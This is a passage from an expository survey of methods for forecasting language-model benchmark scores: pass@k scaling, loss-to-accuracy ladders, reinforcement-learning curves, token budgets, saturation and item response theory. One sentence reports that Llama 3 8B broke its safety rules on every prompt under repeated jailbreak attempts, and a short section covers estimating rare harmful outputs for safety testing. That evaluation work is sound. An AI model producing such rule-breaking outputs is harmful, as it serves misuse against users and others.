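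OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates, whereas most later work takes the logarithm of the average, and the results can be very different. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, its average pass rate is about 45%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 3% because the hard problem dominates. A single pass rate of zero would make OpenAI's average infinite, so OpenAI used only problems that every model had solved at least once.

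Suppose a model's negative log pass rate starts at 3 and is proportional to compute to the power −0.3. Each tenfold increase in compute then roughly halves the negative log pass rate.

| Training compute | −log(pass rate) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 11.9 | 0.0007% |
| 1/10 | 6.0 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.75 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 69% |

The middle column falls steadily, while the last one seems to jump.

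### Success rates that look like zero

The two smallest models in this example would probably both score zero on a test the size of HumanEval with one attempt per problem, although one succeeds nearly 400 times as often as the other. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, a hundred attempts will produce no successes 99% of the time, and even 10,000 attempts will produce none 37% of the time.

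Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a method called PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. It samples answers to an item until r of them have passed, then estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. Easy items need few attempts, which leaves more for hard ones. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and stopped at about 100,000 attempts, so they could detect success rates near one in 100,000.

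When r is this small, the estimates are rough, and they are too high on average because a lucky early success produces a huge estimate. If the true rate is one in 10,000, r/K averages about nine in 10,000 when r is 1 and about two in 10,000 when r is 2.

The researchers trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller models' results to forecast the largest models' performance. For one series they predicted a HumanEval pass rate of 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. To make this forecast, they fitted a separate curve to each problem, using the loss on reference answers to help with problems that small models never solved. Fitting a single curve to the whole benchmark gave a forecast of 6.55%. On a task of guessing films from emoji, the problem-by-problem forecast was about 19% too high.

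An error of 0.05% is remarkable, but the extrapolation was short. The largest model used for fitting had 1.5 billion parameters, and since training text grew in proportion to model size, the target model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as that one.

More attempts also didn't make every task predictable. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, performance accelerated beyond what the power law allows. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even after 100,000 attempts. Multi-step reasoning can't explain the acceleration, since the researchers proved that chaining steps that each follow the law produces slower growth. They suggest that several mechanisms inside the model compete to solve the task and a faster-improving one takes over, but their only evidence is that such a curve fits the results.

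### Why the average follows a power law in k

Pass@k also rises predictably with more attempts, so evaluators can estimate success over thousands of attempts from a smaller number. Earlier studies had found that the negative log of average pass@k falls as a power of k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) noticed that this is odd, because if a model solves an item with probability p on each attempt, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law.

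The explanation is that benchmarks mix items of very different difficulty. If every item had a success rate of 50%, ten attempts would leave only 0.1% of items unsolved. Now suppose that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected share of unsolved items is then

1 / (k + 1)

so ten attempts leave 9% unsolved, a hundred leave 1% and a thousand leave 0.1%. The easy items soon drop out, and the average depends more and more on items with tiny success rates. When few items remain unsolved, their share is almost equal to the negative log of the pass rate, so that quantity follows the same power law.

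More generally, the researchers proved that the negative log pass rate falls as k^(−b) if the density of items near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. A smaller b means more very hard items and slower progress. They confirmed the pattern on mathematics problems and on attempts to get models to break their safety rules. One model, Llama 3 8B, broke its rules on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts. It had no group of prompts on which attempts very rarely succeeded, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

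Estimating the spread of item difficulties is therefore a better way to forecast pass@k than drawing a straight line through the first few points. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that those points aren't independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and that the power law may not hold yet at small k. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1, to the number of successes on each item, and give the hardest items more attempts. Using 10,000 attempts in total, their forecasts were much closer than those of earlier methods to the results from 10,000 attempts on every item. The calculation assumes that each attempt starts afresh, so it doesn't cover a model that reads an error message and tries again.

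### Three scaling laws for pass@k

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) studied evaluations in which the model writes its own answer, as the 2024 paper on multiple-choice tests had called for. The researchers used the eight Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, because Pythia was the only public family they knew of with enough saved checkpoints, a wide enough range of compute and a known amount of training text for each. The models attempted 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems from MATH, and the researchers studied values of k up to 10,000.

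They compared three laws, which differ in what the forecaster needs to know about the model:

−log(pass@k) = E + A / C^α

−log(pass@k) = E + A / N^β + B / D^γ

−log(pass@k) = E + A · (−log G)^κ

C, N and D again stand for compute, parameters and training tokens. G is the average probability the model assigns to the worked solutions supplied with the benchmark. The remaining letters are constants, fitted separately for each law and each k. E, the irreducible term, sets a ceiling on the pass rate.

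The number of attempts per problem, k, changes the curve. On GSM8K with one attempt, E in the compute law was about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would take the pass rate above 14%. By about a hundred attempts, E had fallen to nearly zero. Over the full range of k, the exponent α rose from about 0.12 to 0.38, so extra compute reduced the remaining error faster. Evaluators can choose a k that gives a curve with no plateau, but a forecast of pass@100 doesn't predict how often a user will get a good answer from one attempt.

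Later language models solve nearly all of GSM8K in one attempt, so the ceiling at k = 1 doesn't apply to language models in general. Even for Pythia it is poorly determined. In the law with separate terms for parameters and tokens, E was 3.87 at k = 1, which would put the ceiling at 2%. Yet the researchers proved that this law reduces to the compute law, with the same E, when developers divide compute optimally between model size and training text. The proof also shows that forecasts from compute alone are too optimistic when developers depart from that balance.

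To test the forecasts, the researchers fitted each law to checkpoints that used less compute and predicted the largest model's result after full training. With the compute law, forecasts for 1 and 100 attempts were reliable only if the fit included checkpoints with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit needed checkpoints with at least about a thirtieth.

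Within that range, the error for 1 and 100 attempts levelled off at about 10% of the negative log pass rate. If the true value is 3, which is a pass rate of 5%, a 10% error gives a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%. Using parameters and tokens separately fitted the existing data more closely but barely improved the forecasts.

The law based on reference solutions forecast about as well as the others, slightly better for small k and slightly worse for large k, but its constants were far more stable. On GSM8K, fits to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target gave nearly the final values. This stability would be very useful if it held generally, but on MATH the exponent κ was stable over only about two orders of magnitude, and the researchers don't know why. The law also takes the large model's own G as an input, so forecasting an untrained model's success rate requires forecasting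 its G first.

It is also unclear why the law works. A problem may have a vast number of valid solutions, and the probability a model gives the reference solution need not correspond to its chance of finding any valid one. Training could also undo the relationship, for example if a developer taught a model to imitate the style of the reference solutions without making it better at mathematics.

Pythia's models are small and old by current standards, and the study covers only pretraining, not the later stages that now account for much of a model's skill at mathematics. Both benchmarks consist of mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Some evidence from newer models comes from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, who trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple.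 They fitted HumanEval pass rates with a single formula for both compute and attempts:

log(−log pass@k) = a + b log C + c log k + d (log C)(log k)

where a, b, c and d are fitted constants. The last term lets extra attempts help more as compute grows. They fitted it to runs below 6 × 10²¹ FLOP with up to 32 attempts, and on the data they had held back its average error was 2.8 percentage points. This makes it less likely that the regularity is peculiar to Pythia or to mathematics, but the larger runs used less than ten times the compute of those in the fit, and code is again easy to check.

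### Estimating rare harmful behaviour

The same statistics are useful for behaviour developers want to prevent. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a model that answers a million queries a day will give one such answer a day on average, but a test of a thousand queries will almost certainly find none.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates such risks from small samples. For each query in a test set, it measures the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The danger in a large deployment comes mostly from the queries with the highest p, whereas pass@k with many attempts depends on the items where success is least likely.

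The researchers convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that the highest score should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the size of the deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model seem safe to release.

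Most of these tests measured the probability of a particular harmful text or keyword, which takes less computation than sampling whole answers but is only a stand-in for real harm. A smaller experiment with sampled answers also gave accurate forecasts. The method assumes that test queries resemble those in deployment, an assumption that may not hold when people deliberately look for weaknesses and adapt as they learn. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas a widely used model may answer billions of queries.

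Estimating a very low p by brute force takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number needed by a factor of 10 to 20, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a query's wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one query may not hold for a paraphrase.

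## Forecasting a larger model's score from smaller runs

The pass@k laws predict a score directly from training compute. For multiple-choice benchmarks, forecasters have more often predicted the loss first and then used it to predict the score, because they already know how to extrapolate the loss.

### Two stages and a ladder of small models

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the scores of two openly released OLMo 2 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. One model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens of text, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. They first trained a "ladder" of small models with the same architecture and mixture of text as the two targets. The ladder had four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and they trained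 each size four times, on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Together the 16 runs used less than 1% of the compute used to train the two targets.

The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Measure each small model's task loss, which is the bits per byte of the correct answer, averaged over the benchmark.
2. Fit task loss to the number of parameters N and training tokens D: L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.
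3. Fit an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy: Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.
4. Put the target's N and D into the first formula, and the loss that comes out into the second.

The other letters are constants, which the researchers fitted separately for each benchmark. For step 3 they used about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder runs. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, which keeps the curve sensible on benchmarks where every small model scores badly.

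On four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the forecasts for both targets were within two percentage points of the true scores. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The forecasts were worst on ARC Challenge, where they were off by about 17% of the true score. The larger target used about 200 times the compute of the biggest ladder run, which is a long way to extrapolate accuracy.

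The effect of an error in the predicted loss depends on where the target model falls on the S-shaped curve. Suppose accuracy on a four-option benchmark rises from 25% to 100% as the loss falls, with the curve steepest at a loss of 0.70 and k at −10. If the true loss is 0.70 and the forecast is 0.72, the predicted accuracy is 59% instead of 62.5%. Near the top of the curve, at a loss of 0.40, the same error lowers the predicted accuracy by less than one percentage point.

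Some benchmarks are also noisier than others, and Bhagia and colleagues excluded two from the start because their scores varied too much between checkpoints. Forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter model tended to be worse on benchmarks whose loss fluctuated more over the last ten checkpoints of a small model, with a correlation of 0.82. A developer can therefore use one small run to learn which forecasts to distrust.

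### Straight from compute to accuracy

Krajewski and colleagues argue that going through the loss does more harm than good, because errors in the first stage carry over into the second. They fit accuracy Q directly to compute, with the same power law that forecasters use for pass rates:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

Multiple-choice tests need one correction, because guessing alone earns some points:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

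On a four-option test, an accuracy of 40% becomes 0.2, because it is a fifth of the way from the score expected by guessing (25%) to a perfect score. To find Q_random, the researchers averaged the scores of ten tiny models instead of assuming 25%.

The table starts from an accuracy of 40% and shows what the law predicts for two invented values of α that a forecaster might find hard to tell apart.

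| Extra compute | Accuracy if α = 0.20 | Accuracy if α = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 times | 50% | 48% |
| 100 times | 65% | 61% |
| 1,000 times | 75% | 71% |

Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters, and tested the law on twelve benchmarks. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, leaving out any that scored within five points of chance, and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. When they compared methods on their own data, the two-stage forecasts were off by an average of 4.4 to 4.7 points and the direct law by 1.5. On some benchmarks the two-stage curve fitted the small runs very well but predicted the larger ones badly.

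Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite: predicting accuracy from N and D in a single step gave an average error of more than 30 points. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Krajewski and colleagues corrected for chance, used small runs about three times larger than the largest in Bhagia's ladder, and predicted targets much closer to those runs. Nobody has shown that their law would still beat the two-stage method when extrapolating 200-fold.

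A factor of 6.7 is small compared with the steps developers take. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast for GPT-4 covered a factor of a thousand. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that compute for reinforcement learning alone rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. (Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success.) A two-point error over a factor of 6.7 is therefore weak evidence of how large the error would be one model generation ahead.

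*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the formula with a neural network trained on public checkpoints to predict how accuracy curves continue. The network takes as input the model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, since averaging the losses would hide differences between them. On 66 tasks, its mean error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped laws, and it also worked on model families it had not seen. But it needs the early part of an accuracy curve, so it is better suited to predicting how a run will continue than to predicting a run that hasn't begun.

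### Pooling models that others have trained

Few people outside the large laboratories can train even a ladder. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use about 100 publicly available models instead. The difficulty is that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so points from different families don't fall on one curve. Ruan and colleagues get around this by replacing compute with a measure of ability taken from ordinary benchmarks:

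1. Collect many models' scores on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval.
2. Use principal component analysis, a method that finds the few weighted averages that preserve most of the differences between models. Each model m then has a short list of ability scores, S_m.
3. Fit the error rate E_m on a harder task to those abilities: log(E_m / (1 − E_m)) ≈ β · S_m + α.
4. Within one family f, relate ability to compute: S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f.

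The constants β and α are the same for every family, while θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently family f uses its compute. Among 77 models from 21 families, the first weighted average accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

The researchers tested the law on tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. They fitted it to weaker models, most of which scored near chance, and it predicted fairly well where stronger models would begin to succeed. Predictions from compute alone were much worse. The researchers also published their formulas in May 2024, and four months later the forecasts held up on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open model.

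In another test, they fit the law using only weaker models and then predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. The forecasts were close on two collections of agent tasks, and programming ability had a large weight in both. However, they held back only the top tenth of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and GPT-4 alone on the other.

The prediction also used GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks. It shows that a developer can use a model's scores on cheap tests to estimate its scores on expensive ones, which is useful in itself. For a model that doesn't exist yet, the developer must first use step 4 to forecast its scores on the cheap tests, which again requires several models from one family.

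### Foreseeing a jump before it begins

Extrapolation is hardest when every existing model still scores at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got a signal in that situation by fine-tuning, which here means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuning made the jump above chance happen in weaker models, and using more examples made it happen in weaker models still.

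Their method begins with checkpoints of a small model that all score at chance. They fine-tune each checkpoint several times, with different numbers of examples m, and fit accuracy to the checkpoint's pretraining loss L:

accuracy = a · max(E(m) − L, 0) + b

E(m) = k (log m)^γ + c

The first formula gives a flat line that turns upward once the loss falls below E(m), so E(m) corresponds to the loss threshold that Du and colleagues described. The second formula describes how fine-tuning moves that threshold. Setting m to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of the jump in a model without fine-tuning.

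Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the forecast loss was within 0.1 of the loss at which accuracy began to rise. They then withheld the stronger checkpoints to see how early they could have forecast the jump. On MMLU, they could have done so with 4.3 times less compute than the jump itself needed. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (a test of grammatical judgment) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. They acknowledge that these factors are far smaller than the factor of a thousand for GPT-4, which applied to problems that small models could already sometimes solve.

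A tolerance of 0.1 in the loss can also cover a wide range of model sizes. Snell and colleagues forecast when Llama 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which even the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.16%. They predicted this would happen at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. A model with 325 billion parameters would be nearly five times as large as the biggest Llama 2, but its loss would be only about 0.15 lower. Meta never trained a Llama 2 of that size, so nobody can check the forecast.

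The method is more immediately useful for choosing training text. It correctly predicted that the second OpenLLaMA series, which was trained on different text, would start to improve on MMLU before the first. It is less suited to forecasting the dangerous capabilities that safety teams worry about. Many of these would require an agent to combine several skills, and Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning on one task to help less in such cases.

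*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) adds hints to a benchmark so that small models score above zero without further training. It fits accuracy as a joint function of compute and hint strength, then sets hint strength to zero to forecast scores on the original benchmark. One test was to predict the GSM8K scores of larger models in Marin's Delphi series from the smallest ones.

### How many benchmarks scale predictably

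Most of these successes come from well-known benchmarks, some of which the researchers had screened for noise. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. It plotted each task's score against the models' loss on a separate body of text, and counted scaling as predictable if the points lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation, such as taking the exponential of the loss.

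Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this definition. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, showed no trend, were too noisy, or jumped suddenly. Lourie, Hu and Cho classified tasks by the shape of their curves and did not test how far off a forecast for each task would have been. They counted S-shaped curves as sudden jumps and consider them hard to extrapolate, but the law of Krajewski and colleagues can in principle fit such curves.

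A forecaster may worry more about their finding that the text used to measure loss can change which models look better. Models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, appeared equally good at HellaSwag when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on a collection of computer code, the models trained on C4 looked much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which models looked better.

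They also compared ten tasks that appeared both in Gadre's study and in the experiments behind *DataDecide*, and three of them scaled visibly differently between the two. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's data but followed a clean trend in *DataDecide*. The two groups had used different architectures and prompts, and Gadre's version of the test had fewer answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the *DataDecide* models, but only because the models' losses covered too narrow a range.

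In 2026, Lourie and colleagues returned to the subject in *Small-Scale Experiments* and found a cause that affects the loss itself. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. Their accuracy depended most on how thoroughly they had tuned the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that the developer chooses before training. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no scaling law. With 16, they couldn't estimate one reliably. A law appeared with 64, but it predicted well only with 256.

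Small models need this tuning because they are sensitive to their training settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An irregular trend may therefore be the result of training the smallest models badly. Careful tuning doesn't make long extrapolations safe, however. When the researchers refitted the law to different samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because the estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

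The disagreement between the 39% and the two-point error has several sources, including the choice of tasks and the definition of success. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve established benchmarks and a curve that can bend, and they excluded runs that scored near chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho used every task in an existing study and looked for a nearly straight line.

A benchmark that is predictable for one training mixture can be useless for another. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second series of models on C4 alone, their law still fitted eight general benchmarks, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Results on CommonsenseQA suggest that the form of the test also affects predictability, although the two studies differed in too many details to tell which was responsible.

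The effect of the training recipe is harder to judge because *Small-Scale Experiments* measured how poor tuning affects loss but did not rerun the 46 tasks with well-tuned models. Better tuning might make scores on some of the noisy tasks predictable, but it can't fix comparisons between models trained on different text, because equal loss doesn't imply equal capability for those models.

Current evidence suggests that predictability depends on both the benchmark and the training recipe, so developers have to check whether a benchmark such as HellaSwag is predictable for the models in question. Krajewski and colleagues add that extrapolation is reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task. Hard benchmarks are also underrepresented in this literature. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier methods had not been tried on graduate-level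 science or olympiad programming, which are closer to what developers now want to forecast.

### Reinforcement learning has its own curve

All the methods so far extrapolate from pretraining. Developers now also use a great deal of compute on reinforcement learning, so a forecast for the finished model has to cover both.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on finding out whether this stage is predictable. They describe the share of problems a model solves, R, by a curve that levels off:

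R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the climb is. The formula applies to one model and one set of training problems. Khatri and colleagues preferred it to a power law because its fits were more stable. They left about the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run out of the fits.

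The main test was a training run of an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the rest of the run, up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours held up to 45,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02, so a smaller difference between two recipes may be chance.

A twofold extrapolation is shorter than Krajewski's 6.7-fold one, and it can be an easy test if the run is already near its ceiling. If the success rate starts at 30%, the ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours and B is 1, the model reaches 57.3% after 50,000 hours and 58.6% after 100,000. A forecaster who predicted no change would be off by only 1.3 points. The researchers measured the actual success rates on 1,000 problems set aside from the training collection, and problems of a new kind would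 be a harder test.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and some code, then tracked both on outside benchmarks. They fitted the scores with an S-shaped curve and with a simpler law in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. The two were almost indistinguishable over the fitted range, so the researchers nearly doubled the compute to test the forecasts beyond it. The mathematics run kept close to the simpler law, while the mixed run levelled off, as the S-shaped curve had predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics benchmarks and the overall average, but much less so for coding and planning.

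Small changes to the training recipe can move the ceiling. In one experiment by Khatri and colleagues, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that were ahead early in training ended up behind. For example, runs with small batches improved faster at first than runs with large batches but levelled off at a lower score.

Reinforcement learning also changes how a model's success rate grows with the number of attempts. In most of the cases that Cheng and colleagues examined, it raised the success rate for a single attempt but lowered the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. After training, the model used fewer strategies per problem, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. On a planning task where success had been rare, both success rates rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. A pass@k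 curve fitted to pretrained models therefore may not hold after reinforcement learning.

### Scores as a function of what an agent may spend

The finished model's score still depends on its token budget, because an agent with more tokens can run more tests, back out of dead ends and try again. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on seven benchmarks with up to twelve models. The five main benchmarks allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limit. When the conversation grew too long for the model to take in at once, the program replaced the earlier parts with a summary.

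On several benchmarks, scores kept rising as the budget grew well past the usual limit, including FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions). Newer models usually gained more from a large budget than older ones, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate how much a new generation has improved.

Scores also depended on whether agents received feedback. Agents could submit answers repeatedly. In one condition, the program told them whether each submission was correct and stopped at the first success. In the other, it told them only that their answer had been saved. Like pass@k, a score from the first condition assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of software tasks.

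The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where most of these researchers work, reports that success in its cybersecurity tests rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds three points, raising the success rate from 30% to 60% takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many tokens. Evaluators can extend this trend a short way with little compute, but checking it further out takes far more. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gain of about 25% on public software benchmarks from raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens.

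In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), by contrast, agents on cybersecurity tasks did hardly any better with 5 million tokens than with 2.5 million, and progress slowed markedly after about 150,000. When the agents solved a task, they usually did so quickly, and they didn't use the extra tokens to solve harder ones. A flat curve like this may mean that the model has reached its limit, or that the set-up gives it no good way to use more tokens.

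Models also differ in how much they gain from the same change. *Claw-Eval* (2026) varied the reasoning budget, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts, on 161 general agent tasks. Raising the budget from low to high increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 32.3% to 55.9%, but GPT-5.4's only from 57.8% to 60.2%. The gap between the two models shrank from over 25 points to about 4.

To some extent, a developer can make up for less training compute by letting the model use more tokens when it runs. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 10^1.4, or 25, times as many tokens for the same performance. The ratio varies with the task, and on long, hard tasks larger models gain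 more from each token. A forecast based on training compute alone would not account for the effect of these extra tokens.

Setting budgets in money makes it easier to compare models whose tokens have different prices, and cost is closer to what a buyer wants to know. But prices change, so a curve of score against cost can shift while the model stays the same. An evaluator who records both tokens and cost can redraw the curve when prices change.

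### What has to stay the same

Bhagia and colleagues forecast the MMLU score of a model with a given architecture, mixture of text, number of parameters and number of tokens. Their forecast was for the cloze format of the test, with five worked examples in the prompt. It was also for OLMo 2 at the end of its first stage of pretraining, before a second stage changed the model further. Comparing it with the finished model's score on lettered options therefore doesn't test their forecast.

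A fixed training recipe can still use different settings at different model sizes. The best learning rate changes as models grow, so Bhagia and colleagues used a rule to adjust it for each model in the ladder. The rule, or the effort spent on tuning, has to stay the same across sizes. If a laboratory tunes its large model carefully and its small ones hardly at all, part of the apparent benefit of scale comes from the tuning.

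For an agent, the forecast also has to specify the tools, the token budget, the number of submissions and whether the agent is told if a submission is correct. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of scores against tokens and comparing generations of models over the same range of budgets. A developer could then forecast how the curve will move instead of just one point on it. However, the studies of reinforcement learning and of token budgets have so far mostly varied one kind of compute at a time.

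Outsiders usually can't hold any of this fixed, because they see only finished models from many laboratories. Training after pretraining can also change a model's score a good deal without changing its pretraining compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates a boundary near the top of the scores that models with a given amount of pretraining compute have reached, then checks whether it moves as new models appear. If the boundary rises, developers have learned to get more out of the same pretraining compute, and a forecast based on the old boundary will be too low. Trends over release dates, such as the one Pimpale and colleagues used for SWE-bench Verified, include these improvements but can't show how much of the progress came from compute.

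## Placing models and tasks on one scale of ability and difficulty

Forecasting a benchmark score is useful only while models still score differently on that benchmark. Language models now solve nearly all of GSM8K, for example, so a forecast for the next model would be near 100% whatever its ability. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. Tracking progress over several years therefore requires moving to harder benchmarks and having a way to compare scores on the new ones with scores on the old.

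### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if chance alone could explain the differences among the best models and their scores are near the highest that seems attainable. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they took the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ and calculated

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly how large a difference chance would produce between two equally good models. When the gap is small compared with SE, S is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues class an S of at least 0.7 as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met that threshold, including 14 with an S of at least 0.9.

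The count of 29 depends a good deal on how the formula treats the number of items in a benchmark. The standard error normally shrinks as that number grows, but Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate. If the top five models score between 90% and 92% on 1,000 items, S is 0.93 with this adjustment and 0.09 without it. Dropping the adjustment leaves the benchmarks in much the same order, but only 18% of them stay in the same saturation band, out of five. S also doesn't measure how high the scores are. Five models that all scored about 20% would get a high S, although the researchers call that stagnation.

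Benchmarks with more items were less saturated. This partly follows from the formula, since more items mean a smaller standard error. In the example above, going from 1,000 items to 10,000 lowers S from 0.93 to 0.78 with no change in the scores. Expert-curated benchmarks were also less saturated than others of similar age, and a few benchmarks, such as the puzzles of ARC-AGI, still separated models after long exposure. The saturated share rose from 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself.

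Keeping test questions private made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. There is stronger evidence on answer format: the 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as the 28 with closed formats such as multiple choice. Open-ended answers remove the clues that listed options provide, but they don't seem to delay saturation.

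### Ability, difficulty and the logistic curve

People who design exams for students have long had to compare scores from different tests. Their solution, item response theory, estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together, on a single scale. In its fuller form, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The guessing floor, c, is the success rate of someone with no relevant ability, such as 0.25 on a question with four options. If c is 0, a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the success rate rises with ability around that point.

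The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, sets c to 0 and a to 1, so items differ only in difficulty. Suppose one AI model has an ability of 2 and another has an ability of 3.

| Item difficulty | Success rate at ability 2 | Success rate at ability 3 | Items needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98.2% | 99.3% | about 760 |
| 2.5 | 38% | 62% | about 31 |

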